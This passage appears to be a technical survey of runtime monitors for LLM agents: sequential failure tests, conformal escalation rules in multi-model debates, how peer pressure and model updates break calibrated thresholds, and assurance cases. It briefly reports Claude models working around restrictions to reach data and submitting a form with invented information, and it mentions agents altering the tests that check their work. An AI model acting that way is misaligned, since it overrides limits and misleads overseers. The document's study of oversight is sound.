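Let Sₜ be the verifier's score after step t. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, meaning that its final output will be correct. If p₁ is the density of score sequences from successful runs and p₀ the density for failing runs, E-valuator measures the evidence of failure by

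Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ).

With the true densities, Mₜ would be a test martingale, the wealth of a bettor who bets that the run will fail. By Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α would then give a false-alarm rate of at most α without calibration. No other valid bet would have a higher expected log wealth on failing runs.

Nobody knows the true densities, so the developer estimates the ratio from runs with known outcomes. For each step t, the developer trains a classifier that takes the first t scores and estimates the probability gₜ that the run will succeed. If π is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

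Mₜ ≈ (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 60% of the hospital agent's runs succeed, and after three steps the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. Then M₃ = (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, so scores like these are six times as common in failing runs as in successful ones. The ratio also accounts for the run's length, because the classifier for step t is trained only on runs that reached step t. If failing runs tend to be longer, reaching step 40 is itself evidence of failure.

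Sadhuka and colleagues show that calibrating the verifier and stopping any run whose chance of success falls below α does not limit the false-alarm rate to α. Suppose that α is 0.01 and that, of 100,000 runs, 99,000 get a score of 0.005 and 1,000 get a score of 0.5. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 495 of the low-scoring runs and 500 of the others would succeed if allowed to finish. Stopping every run with a score below 0.01 would stop 495 of these 995 runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50% instead of 1%.

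### Setting the threshold

An estimated ratio is not an exact martingale, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using a second half of the calibration data, which played no part in training the classifiers:

1. For each successful run in this half, record the highest value that M reached at any step. A given threshold would have stopped the run exactly when this maximum exceeds it.
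2. Sort the n maxima from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is the smallest number that satisfies P[Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k] ≤ δ.

Here Bin(n, 1 − α) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α.

Taking the maximum turns a run of any length into a single number, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for a single-input detector with a fixed calibration set. Let q be the level that the maximum of a successful run exceeds with probability α. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n maxima are below q, and k is chosen so that this happens with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, a future successful run has at most a probability α of ever setting off the alarm.

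The calculation also gives a minimum calibration size. The highest threshold available is the largest of the n maxima, and it is too low only if all n maxima are below q, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. This must be at most δ, so

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the developer needs 59 successful runs. With 58, the probability that the threshold is too low would be 5.1%, which exceeds δ, so E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never stops a run. If 60% of runs succeed and half of the data are used to set the threshold, the hospital needs about 200 labelled runs in total.

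With 59 successful runs, E-valuator stops a new run only if it looks worse at some step than any of the 59 did. With 200, the threshold drops to the fifth-highest of the 200 runs' maximums, and the average false-alarm rate is about 2.5%.

### Experiments with three agents

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of questions with known answers. Three covered mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and AIME), and the others covered general or medical knowledge (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, called tools such as a search function, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5 or a process-reward model. The verifier's scores separated successful runs from failing ones only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70.

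In the main experiments they calibrated on a fifth of each dataset and tested on the rest, over 50 random splits. E-valuator's false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on every dataset and at every α they tried. On HotpotQA with α = 0.4, the results were:

| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the verifier's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
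| Estimated density ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, threshold set by E-valuator's method | 12% | 36% |

The first two rules exceeded the 40% limit. The last one stayed well below it but missed most failures, so E-valuator's higher detection rate comes from the density ratio. The 12% may be due to the verifier writing its probabilities as text. If it used only a few round numbers, as the language models in the phishing study did, there were few distinct thresholds to choose from.

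A false-alarm rate of 31% would be too high for many uses. Suppose 600 of a hospital's 1,000 runs would succeed. At these rates, E-valuator would stop 186 of them, along with 312 of the 400 failing runs. Staff would have to handle all 498 stopped runs, more than a third of which needed no help, and 88 failing runs would finish without an alarm. About 82% of finished runs would be correct, up from 60% without E-valuator.

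E-valuator also stopped failing runs earlier. On MATH with α = 0.3, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the other rules took at least 6.8. Stopping early reduced the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49% and used 84% of the tokens. Three of the other rules needed over 98% of the tokens for a similar accuracy. Many of the alarms on MATH came after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues conclude that the first action matters a lot for success, but the verifier may just have given low scores to hard questions.

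The splits were random, so the calibration and test runs came from the same distribution. These experiments therefore do not show how E-valuator performs in a new environment. The tasks were also harmless, so a late alarm only wasted tokens, whereas an agent that submits requests to insurers could do damage before the alarm.

### Limiting missed failures

Like the conformal tests, E-valuator limits false alarms but not missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer can limit misses instead by swapping the two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail, and the developer sets the threshold from failing calibration runs. The test clears a run once there is enough evidence that it will succeed. With α = δ = 0.05, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the test clears at most 5% of failing runs. The hospital would have to treat every run as unsafe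 until the test cleared it, so the agent could read records and draft a request but not submit it. The guarantee would not limit how many good runs the test held up.

The swapped test needs at least 59 failing runs to set its threshold. If the agent fails in 2% of runs, the hospital would have to label about 5,900 runs to get them.

A harder problem is that future failures must resemble the calibration failures. In primary care, the agent may fail mostly by leaving out attachments, and the verifier may give those requests low scores. In spine surgery, an insurer may have a rule that neither the agent nor the verifier takes into account. The agent's requests then get high scores at every step, but the insurer rejects them. The calibration set contains no failures of this kind, so the 5% limit does not cover them. New environments tend to bring new kinds of failure, so this assumption is doubtful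 in exactly the situation where the hospital wants the agent to defer.

The original version of E-valuator requires only that successful runs continue to look like earlier successful runs. A new environment can break this requirement too, for instance if successful runs take more steps there, but this causes extra interruptions rather than extra missed failures.

Other changes can also invalidate the calibration. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, points out that developers must re-estimate an agent's failure probabilities from new runs whenever they update the underlying language model. Repeated runs of the same task also cause problems because they are not independent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which certifies AI judges' decisions about agent runs, reports that its error guarantee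 becomes too optimistic when the data include several runs per task.

E-valuator's guarantee also depends on how success is defined. In its experiments, a run succeeded if the final answer was correct, however the agent had obtained it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping, for example to reach data behind a fee. If the data led to a correct answer, E-valuator would count the run as a success, and its guarantee would limit how often it stopped such runs. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that in another case a model submitted a form containing invented information to a real website on 18 July, and that Anthropic found this in its logs 72 days later. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these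 cases to be minimal. It still turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. The form submission shows that a developer may not learn of such a failure for weeks, though these cases don't show how often agents fail to stop.

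### Agents' stated confidence

An agent could also act as its own verifier by stating, after each step, how likely it is to succeed. Lin and colleagues tested this against a very simple baseline that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. They used HotpotQA, with at most six steps per run, and ALFWorld, with at most 50. The AUROCs over all steps were:

| Model and task | Stated confidence | Step count |
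|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The small difference on HotpotQA could be due to chance. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence beat the step count on HotpotQA, where the step count was no better than random guessing. But Gemini was overconfident at every step, and its probabilities were less accurate than the baseline's. Stated confidence therefore did not consistently beat the step count, and the long-run evidence comes only from two fairly small models.

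The step count works well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early while failing ones continue towards the limit. In the Qwen3.5-9B data, runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. However, pooling all the steps favours the step count as a baseline. At step 10, for example, every run gets the same score, so the step count cannot help decide which of two runs to stop. Pooling may also explain part of Llama's worse-than-chance result, because Llama's stated confidence rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, and most runs that got that far were failing.

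All four models were overconfident late in a run. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success by 12 percentage points over the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 points over the last ten. Averaging over all steps would partly hide these errors because they have opposite signs.

Lin and colleagues also found that in Qwen3.5-9B's runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through, and the model's average confidence in that action was 86%. In 60% of these runs the agent later got back to the same distance from the goal as before the error, but only 10% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used to undo the damage. An alarm raised only once the damage is obvious would therefore come too late for most of these runs.

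A developer can still use stated confidence as the score in E-valuator. Because E-valuator has a separate classifier for each step, it can learn that a confidence of 85% means less at step 40 than at step 5. But if the stated confidence were uninformative, E-valuator would detect few failures beyond those it could detect from the length of the run alone.

### Adding up risk across stages and agents

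Some agents consist of separate stages that different teams have already calibrated. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies what developers can guarantee about the whole chain. Error rates can add up across stages as they do across steps, so the standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted total equally among the stages. This is stricter than necessary when stages fail on the same inputs. If two stages each fail 5% of the time, and fail together 3% of the time, at least one fails 7% of the time, not 10%.

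Li used six open language models and two datasets to test a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Each stage produced a conformal prediction set, and both sets were meant to contain the right label at least 90% of the time. On average, they did so 92.7% of the time. But when Li applied a classifier calibrated on one dataset to traffic from the other, its prediction sets missed the right label every time, even in a case where its top guess was right 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so a developer could have noticed this failure without labels.

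The Bonferroni correction becomes impractical for long runs. With 50 steps and a total error rate of 10%, it allows each step an error rate of only 0.2%. A conformal outlier test at that level needs at least 499 calibration examples for each step before it can flag anything.

Risk also adds up when agents start other agents. If each of 100 agents independently had a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one did would be 39%. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) proposes a way to keep the total risk of such a group within a budget. Its theorem assumes that the risk estimates are valid, and the paper acknowledges that distribution shift or a strategic attack may break the calibration behind them.

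*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) limits the probability of irreversible harm instead of the probability of a wrong answer. Engineers choose a few yes/no facts that describe the state of a task, such as whether the agent has a backup of a file. The method estimates from logs how actions change these facts, and makes no optimistic assumption where the logs contain too little data. A filter restricts the agent's actions so that the probability of an unsafe outcome within a bounded task stays below a chosen ceiling. The certificate covers any agent that acts through the filter, so it can still hold if the model changes. The experiments included three language models that had not produced the logs. The certificate could fail if the environment starts to respond differently to the same actions, and it does not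 cover harms that the chosen facts leave out.

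## Deciding when to escalate when models see each other's answers

A developer can have several models discuss a question before the system acts on their answer. Lin and colleagues note that agreement between models is informative only if their errors are sufficiently independent. Models that read each other's answers can adopt each other's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that doesn't rely on agreement. The system builds a set of plausible answers, acts if the set contains exactly one, and hands the question to a person if it contains none or several.

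### Building the set

In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds. In each round, every model stated a probability for each option, and the system averaged the three models' probabilities. An option's nonconformity score is 1 minus its average probability P(y|x).

To set the threshold, the developer runs the same debate on n calibration questions and records the score of the right answer to each. The threshold q is the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The set for a new question x is

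C(x) = {every option y with P(y|x) ≥ 1 − q}.

These are exactly the options whose conformal p-value is above α. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the set's coverage (the probability that it contains the right answer) is therefore at least 1 − α.

Suppose a hospital's agent must choose one of four diagnosis codes for an insurance request, and 99 calibration cases with α = 0.1 give a threshold of q = 0.7. The prediction set contains every code with an average probability of at least 0.3. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two codes, and a staff member chooses between them. If the first code had a probability of 0.9, it would be the only code in the set, and the agent would submit it.

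The guarantee limits wrong actions only loosely. The rule can act on a wrong answer only if the set leaves out the right one, which happens on at most a share α of all questions. But if α is 5% and the rule acts on only 20% of questions, up to a quarter of its actions could be wrong. The guarantee also requires the developer to fix the debate round in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round in which only one answer remains.

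Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with up to ten options. All three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 586 questions, and with α = 5% the rule escalated 81.9% of these. It also escalated 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the models agreed on the right answer, so when the models agreed, more than two thirds of its escalations were unnecessary. Acting only when the top average probability reached 0.95 worked about as well, escalating 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones.

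The results varied widely by subject. In law, the rule escalated 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also 95.9% of the right ones. In mathematics, it escalated only 11.4% of the wrong agreements. The models' majority answer was right on about 94% of the mathematics questions, so sets with a single answer already came close to 95% coverage, and the rule needed few escalations to meet the guarantee.

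### Calibrated alone, tested among peers

Wang and colleagues calibrated on the debates themselves, so their threshold accounts for how much the models usually influence each other. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested what happens when a developer calibrates models while they answer alone and then lets them see other models' answers.

Hu and Su used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2) and two question sets, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Each model first answered alone, then received the same question with six one-line messages from invented peers, each naming an answer. They set the threshold using the solo answers to half of the questions, tested it on the other half with the peers present, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits.

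With a target of 90%, coverage was 90.0% when the models answered alone and 73.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. When the peers disagreed or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%.

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities, as Wang and colleagues' rule does. Averaging didn't cancel the effect, since all four models had read the same messages. The pool's overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%. It fell from 87% to 47% on the tenth of questions whose right answers had only just made it into the set, but only from 100% to 97% on the 30% where the pool had been most confident in the right answer.

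On questions where the peers flipped the pool's top answer from right to wrong, the rule acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. For single models, this share ranged from 0.2% for Gemma to 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model that Hu and Su tested separately. Qwen2.5-32B was also the most confident model before it saw its peers' answers.

Each split had about 150 test questions for the pool, and about 64 of the answers flipped, so 12.1% means that the rule acted on about eight flipped answers. It acted on 9.2% of all questions, or about 14, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone. Most flipped answers therefore went to a person, and wrong actions stayed below 10% of all questions, the limit that 90% coverage would have implied. But more than half of the rule's actions were wrong.

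### Same question, different score

In the diagnosis-code example, suppose the right code has a probability of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.35. Both pass the threshold of 0.3, so the agent escalates. The agent then reads several messages that name the wrong code, and the probabilities change to 0.15 and 0.80. Only the wrong code now passes the threshold, so the agent submits it.

Let F₀ be the cumulative distribution of the right answer's score when the models answer alone, and F₁ the distribution when they see the peers. The loss of coverage is

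F₀(q) − F₁(q) = P(the right answer drops out of the set) − P(it enters the set).

In one run, 19.8% of right answers dropped out and 3.2% entered, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

If the input is defined as the question alone, showing a model its peers' answers causes neither covariate shift nor concept shift, because the questions and their right answers stay the same. A detector that uses only the questions therefore raises an alarm no more often than it would without the peers. Reweighting the calibration questions, the usual repair for covariate shift, also has no effect, because every question is as common as before and gets a weight of 1.

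However, the models' outputs do change, so a monitor that reads them could detect the failure. In Hu and Su's test, the share of questions on which the pool acted fell from 45% to 9%. A developer could see this drop without any labels, though Hu and Su describe the failure as silent. The failure would be much harder to detect if only a few questions came with misleading answers from peers.

### Attempted repairs

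Hu and Su first gave each model its own threshold. With misleading peers, coverage was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. Qwen and Gemma had been about equally confident when they answered alone, but the peers lowered Qwen's average probability for the right answer by 0.75 and Gemma's by only 0.15. Developers therefore have to test a model with peers present to find out how vulnerable it is.

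Another way of building the sets eliminated wrong actions, but only because nearly every set contained all four options. Two other changes had more useful effects on the pool:

| Calibration | Coverage target | Coverage just above the threshold | Flipped answers acted on | All questions acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 90% | 47% | 12.1% | 9.2% |
| Models alone, stricter target | 95% | 74% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
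| Models with misleading peers | 90% | 84% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Only calibration with misleading peers restored overall coverage to 90%. It did so by enlarging the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, so the system escalated nearly everything. This method also requires calibration questions with known answers and the same kind of misleading messages. Hu and Su argue that the developer would have to know in advance which questions will come with such messages, in which case removing the messages would be simpler.

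That last requirement may be avoidable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) describes a method for systems whose operating conditions vary. The developer calibrates separately under each condition on a list and always uses the loosest of the resulting thresholds. A looser threshold can only add answers to a set, so coverage is at least 1 − α under every listed condition. If the list included misleading peers, the developer wouldn't need to know which questions had them. But the system would escalate more often even when its peers were honest, and the guarantee wouldn't cover kinds of influence missing from the list.

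### The transcript as part of the input

One could object that the model's input includes the peers' messages as well as the question. On that view, the input changes while the right answer stays the same, so this is a covariate shift after all.

This helps with detection, because a detector that takes the messages as input can detect that something is new, but it doesn't make reweighting work, because models calibrated alone have no examples with peer messages to give more weight to. Hu and Su add that someone who controls the messages can change them in response to the developer's estimates, so there may be no fixed distribution to reweight towards.

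The objection is stronger for a system like Wang and colleagues', where the calibration examples are full debates. If the same models keep debating in the same way, old and new debates are exchangeable and the guarantee holds, even for mistakes the models pick up from each other. The guarantee can fail if one of the models later develops a fault or comes under someone else's control. A detector might miss this change because unanimity is normal in such debates. The models in Wang and colleagues' test ended in agreement on 97% of questions.

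### How strong peer pressure is

The models Hu and Su tested date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The questions were multiple choice, the models answered without reasoning first, and the peers were scripts that gave no arguments. Studies with other setups have found effects of very different sizes.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026), Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave up 22.8% of their right answers on general exam questions, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on questions about obscure facts. Model size made no clear difference. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani found a lower rate, 13.3%, across 12 open models and nine tasks, and 6.7% when the models reasoned before answering.

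Many newer models reason by default, so the effect on them may be smaller. But Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning clearly helped only where a model could work out the answer itself. Other instructions that made models resist wrong peers also made them reject right ones. With the best published method they tested on the exam questions, the share of right answers that models kept rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers that models corrected fell by 15.3 points.

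A wrong answer can sway a model even when it isn't attributed to another model. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small open models a wrong answer repeated six times without saying who had given it. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check their work. They abandoned 80.4% when the wrong answer appeared as a retrieved reference. A single model that looks things up could therefore have the same problem as a group of models that talk to each other.

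### Settings, prompts and model versions

Ordinary engineering changes can also shift the scores. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied only the numerical precision and the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, coverage averaged 90.2% across eight small models when the settings matched those used for calibration, and 63.9% when they didn't. On a dataset of phone commands, coverage fell by only a few points on average.

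For example, suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the set includes every option with at least 0.25. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The order stays the same, but the second option drops out of the set, so the system acts instead of escalating.

Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a confidence threshold meant to keep errors below 10% of the questions a model answered. A more formal prompt barely changed the error rate, but a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibration lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36% of questions instead of 67%.

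Updating a model can change a threshold's false-alarm rate while barely changing AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's quality. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that read a model's activations to flag harmful prompts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless ones. They updated the model but kept the probes and thresholds fixed. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, because harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones after both sets of scores had shifted.

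This is fairly easy to fix if the developer knows about the update. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase. But *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that providers also change safety classifiers and the rules that route requests between models, sometimes without telling anyone. A hospital that rents its models may not know it needs to recalibrate.

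Tools can change a model's confidence too. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either web search or a code interpreter. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 86% without a tool to 91% with web search, and to 97% after it was trained to use the search. On a set of mathematics problems, its average confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% without a tool to 91% with the code interpreter, and to 89% after training. A threshold calibrated without tools could therefore be too lenient for the agent with web search and too strict for the one with the code interpreter.

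Memory is harder to deal with than a new prompt or model version. A developer can recalibrate once after either of those, but an agent with memory may change a little with every task. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that compressing an agent's memory can turn hearsay into confident statements, which the agent then trusts because the original source is gone. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory gave more unsafe responses than an agent without it on the same stream of emails. Neither paper tested a conformal threshold, but both suggest that an agent's answer to the same request can depend on what it has stored since calibration.

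## Putting the guarantees into an assurance case

A new prompt, an unannounced model update or a few misleading messages can invalidate a threshold while the software that applies it keeps running. A developer who relies on a guarantee therefore needs a record, such as an assurance case, of the conditions the guarantee depends on, the evidence that those conditions hold, and the events that would end them.

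### Claims, arguments and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of such a case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent rarely edits unfamiliar code without asking". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test log. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for example that the code in the tests resembles the code the agent will work on.

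*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, the usual way to draw an assurance case. It divides a top claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Separate boxes hold the assumptions and the context (the system, task and environment that a claim covers).

A defeater is a specific reason a step of the argument may fail. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, by Eilers, Burton and colleagues, gives examples from an argument that includes an out-of-distribution detector. The developer may have defined the operating environment incompletely, which undermines the context. The tests may leave out rare cases, which undermines the evidence. The list of possible causes of failure may have gaps, which undermines the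 inference from evidence to claim.

Their detector monitored a simulated agent that moved around a ten-by-ten grid and had to avoid obstacles, including one of a kind absent from its training. It compared the actions that several separately trained agents would take and treated disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. Without a detector, the average probability of hitting the unknown obstacle was 4.2%. A simple version of the detector reduced it to 0.39% and a refined version to 0.25%, both with a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Only the refined version would meet a safety target of 0.3%.

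This is a good example of evidence for a numerical claim, but it has a serious defeater. The refined version subtracts the disagreement that the agents would show if the unknown obstacle were a familiar one. Eilers and colleagues did this in the experiment by replacing the unknown obstacle with a known one, so they had to know which obstacle was unknown. A deployed detector would have to identify the unknown obstacle without that information. Eilers and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable familiar comparison to future work.

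### Detection across a system's life

Paterson and colleagues describe AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for one machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its environment and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for the component.
3. Justify the data for training and testing.
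4. Justify the way the developer trained the model.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in its training data.
6. Show that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is part of the working system.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and has a template for the argument that uses it. A failure at one stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional components such as image classifiers, so a developer has to adapt it for a language-model agent.

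Hodge and colleagues show where out-of-distribution detection fits into a similar life cycle. During specification, the developer sets the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the safety case is meant to hold. Some unfamiliar inputs fall outside this domain, such as a Chinese traffic sign for a car built for Europe. Others fall inside it, such as a rare European sign, but the model may have seen too few examples to recognise them.

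A conformal detector does not separate these cases, because it is calibrated on the data the developer collected, not on the domain's written definition. It may flag the rare European sign and accept a Chinese one that looks European. The developer therefore also needs an explicit check of the domain's boundaries, where simple rules can express them.

While preparing the data, developers can use detectors to find gaps and wrong labels. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which wrong training labels made detection worse overall, in ways that were hard to predict. In operation, the detector needs an update strategy, which sets out who responds to an alert, what they do immediately, and how they fix the cause. Hodge and colleagues stress that this strategy affects the system's architecture, since an alarm is useful only if it can reach a person or a safe fallback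 in time.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to attach measurements to safety claims, according to Herd and Heinemann (2026) in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts against the particular claim the indicator belongs to. The number of low-confidence classifications is an early indicator, and the number of accidents is a late one. Some standards and regulations for medical devices require a safety case, according to Paterson and colleagues.

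Aviation sets limits on how often a function may fail. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give the example of flight control, whose failure probability must be at most 10⁻⁹ per hour under the guideline ARP 4754. A developer has to convert such a limit into one for the detector. Suppose unfamiliar conditions arise once in 1,000 hours, and one missed case in 100 leads to a catastrophe. The miss rate can then be at most

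10⁻⁹ / (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 10⁻⁴.

To support this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 unfamiliar trials without a single miss.

### A software-maintenance agent

Suppose a company has an agent that fixes bugs and updates libraries. The company has tested it on web services written in Python, and wants to claim that the agent stops and asks a maintainer when a code base is unlike those. Before each task, a separate program computes a nonconformity score from the repository's source files, build scripts and tests. If the score is too high, ordinary software removes the agent's permission to write and sends a question to the maintainer. The agent cannot override this, so the argument doesn't depend on the model stopping itself when it detects an unfamiliar code base.

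The company still needs support for each of the four claims:

| Claim | Theorem that could support it | Assumption to argue separately | Test evidence | Event that withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | Conformal outlier test: limits the share of familiar inputs flagged | New familiar code bases are exchangeable with the calibration ones | Alarms on familiar code bases collected after calibration | A new user group, or an update to the scoring program |
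| Few misses | Garov and Chaudhuri's distance rule: no misses beyond a known distance | Every unfamiliar code base is that far from all familiar ones | Misses on unfamiliar code bases, counted by kind | An unfamiliar code base of an untested kind |
| A prompt alarm | CUSUM: the smallest worst-case delay for a given average run length | Tasks are independent, with known distributions before and after the change | Delays when replaying past changes, including the longest | New kinds of change, or a new order of tasks |
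| Correct when not deferring | SeqRejectron: limits excess cost compared with an expert | The class of policies contains the expert's, and the right actions have not changed | Expert review of randomly chosen finished tasks | A model update, new tools or new coding rules |

An easily overlooked defeater of the false-alarm claim is that the logged tasks may come from too few repositories. Suppose the company has logs of 2,000 tasks from only 40 repositories. Tasks in the same repository resemble each other, so the sample size for a claim about new code bases should be 40, not 2,000. Even if the detector flags only repositories that score higher than all 40, there is a 12.9% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that it flags more than 5% of familiar ones. The company needs at least 45 repositories to state a 5% limit with 90% confidence. The claim also fails if the company chose repositories that were easy to install,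 because ordinary ones would then get high scores.

The theorem for misses is of little use here. One changed line in a configuration file can point a program at the live database instead of a test copy, so a dangerous code base may be very similar to a familiar one. The company has to rely on tests, and its testers may choose code that is obviously different, such as software for a washing machine. A Python service built on the company's own unusual framework would be a harder test and probably a more common case.

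For the prompt-alarm claim, suppose the company starts moving its services to a new framework. By Lorden's bound, with an average run length of 1,000 tasks and a divergence of 0.1, even the best monitor has a worst-case average delay of about 69 tasks. At 50 tasks a day, that is more than a day of the agent's work. The defeaters are that the move may be gradual and that tasks from one repository may arrive together, which would violate the independence assumption.

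SeqRejectron's theorem needs far too many recorded runs for a language-model agent, so the claim about correct behaviour also rests mainly on tests. Experts could review a random sample of finished tasks, but this would be weak evidence if they only checked that the software's tests passed, because the agent might have changed those tests. Approval from other models would not prove the work correct either, since models that see each other's answers can adopt the same mistake.

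An event can invalidate one claim and leave another intact. Suppose the company gives the agent a tool that changes database structures. The scoring program reads only the repository, so its false-alarm rate stays the same. But no earlier test covered the new actions, so the company has to withdraw the claim about correct behaviour until it tests them. If data scientists start using the agent on their notebooks, the false-alarm claim fails too.

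Lee and colleagues point out that a provider may update the language model outside the owner's control. The company therefore also needs a way to detect updates, and a rule that removes the agent's write access until someone has repeated the relevant tests. Without this rule, the agent would keep working under a claim that no longer has any support.

### What the flags cost

Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar code base, and that the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%. Of 100,000 tasks, 99,900 are then familiar and 100 are not:

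| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 |

Of the 5,085 flags, 90 are true, or about one in 57. At ten minutes per flag, a maintainer would need about 850 hours to check them all. Someone who has dismissed fifty false alarms may dismiss the next flag without looking. This possibility is a defeater for any claim that the handover makes the system safe.

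The detector is still useful, because only about 1 in 9,500 of the tasks it lets through is unfamiliar, compared with 1 in 1,000 before screening. An assurance case should report both the remaining risk and the work needed to achieve it.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% with no loss of detection. A conformal test at that level needs at least 1,109 calibration examples before it can flag anything. It may be easier to automate the first response to a flag, for example by running the agent in a copy of the repository where it can do no harm.

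### Three hundred trials without a miss

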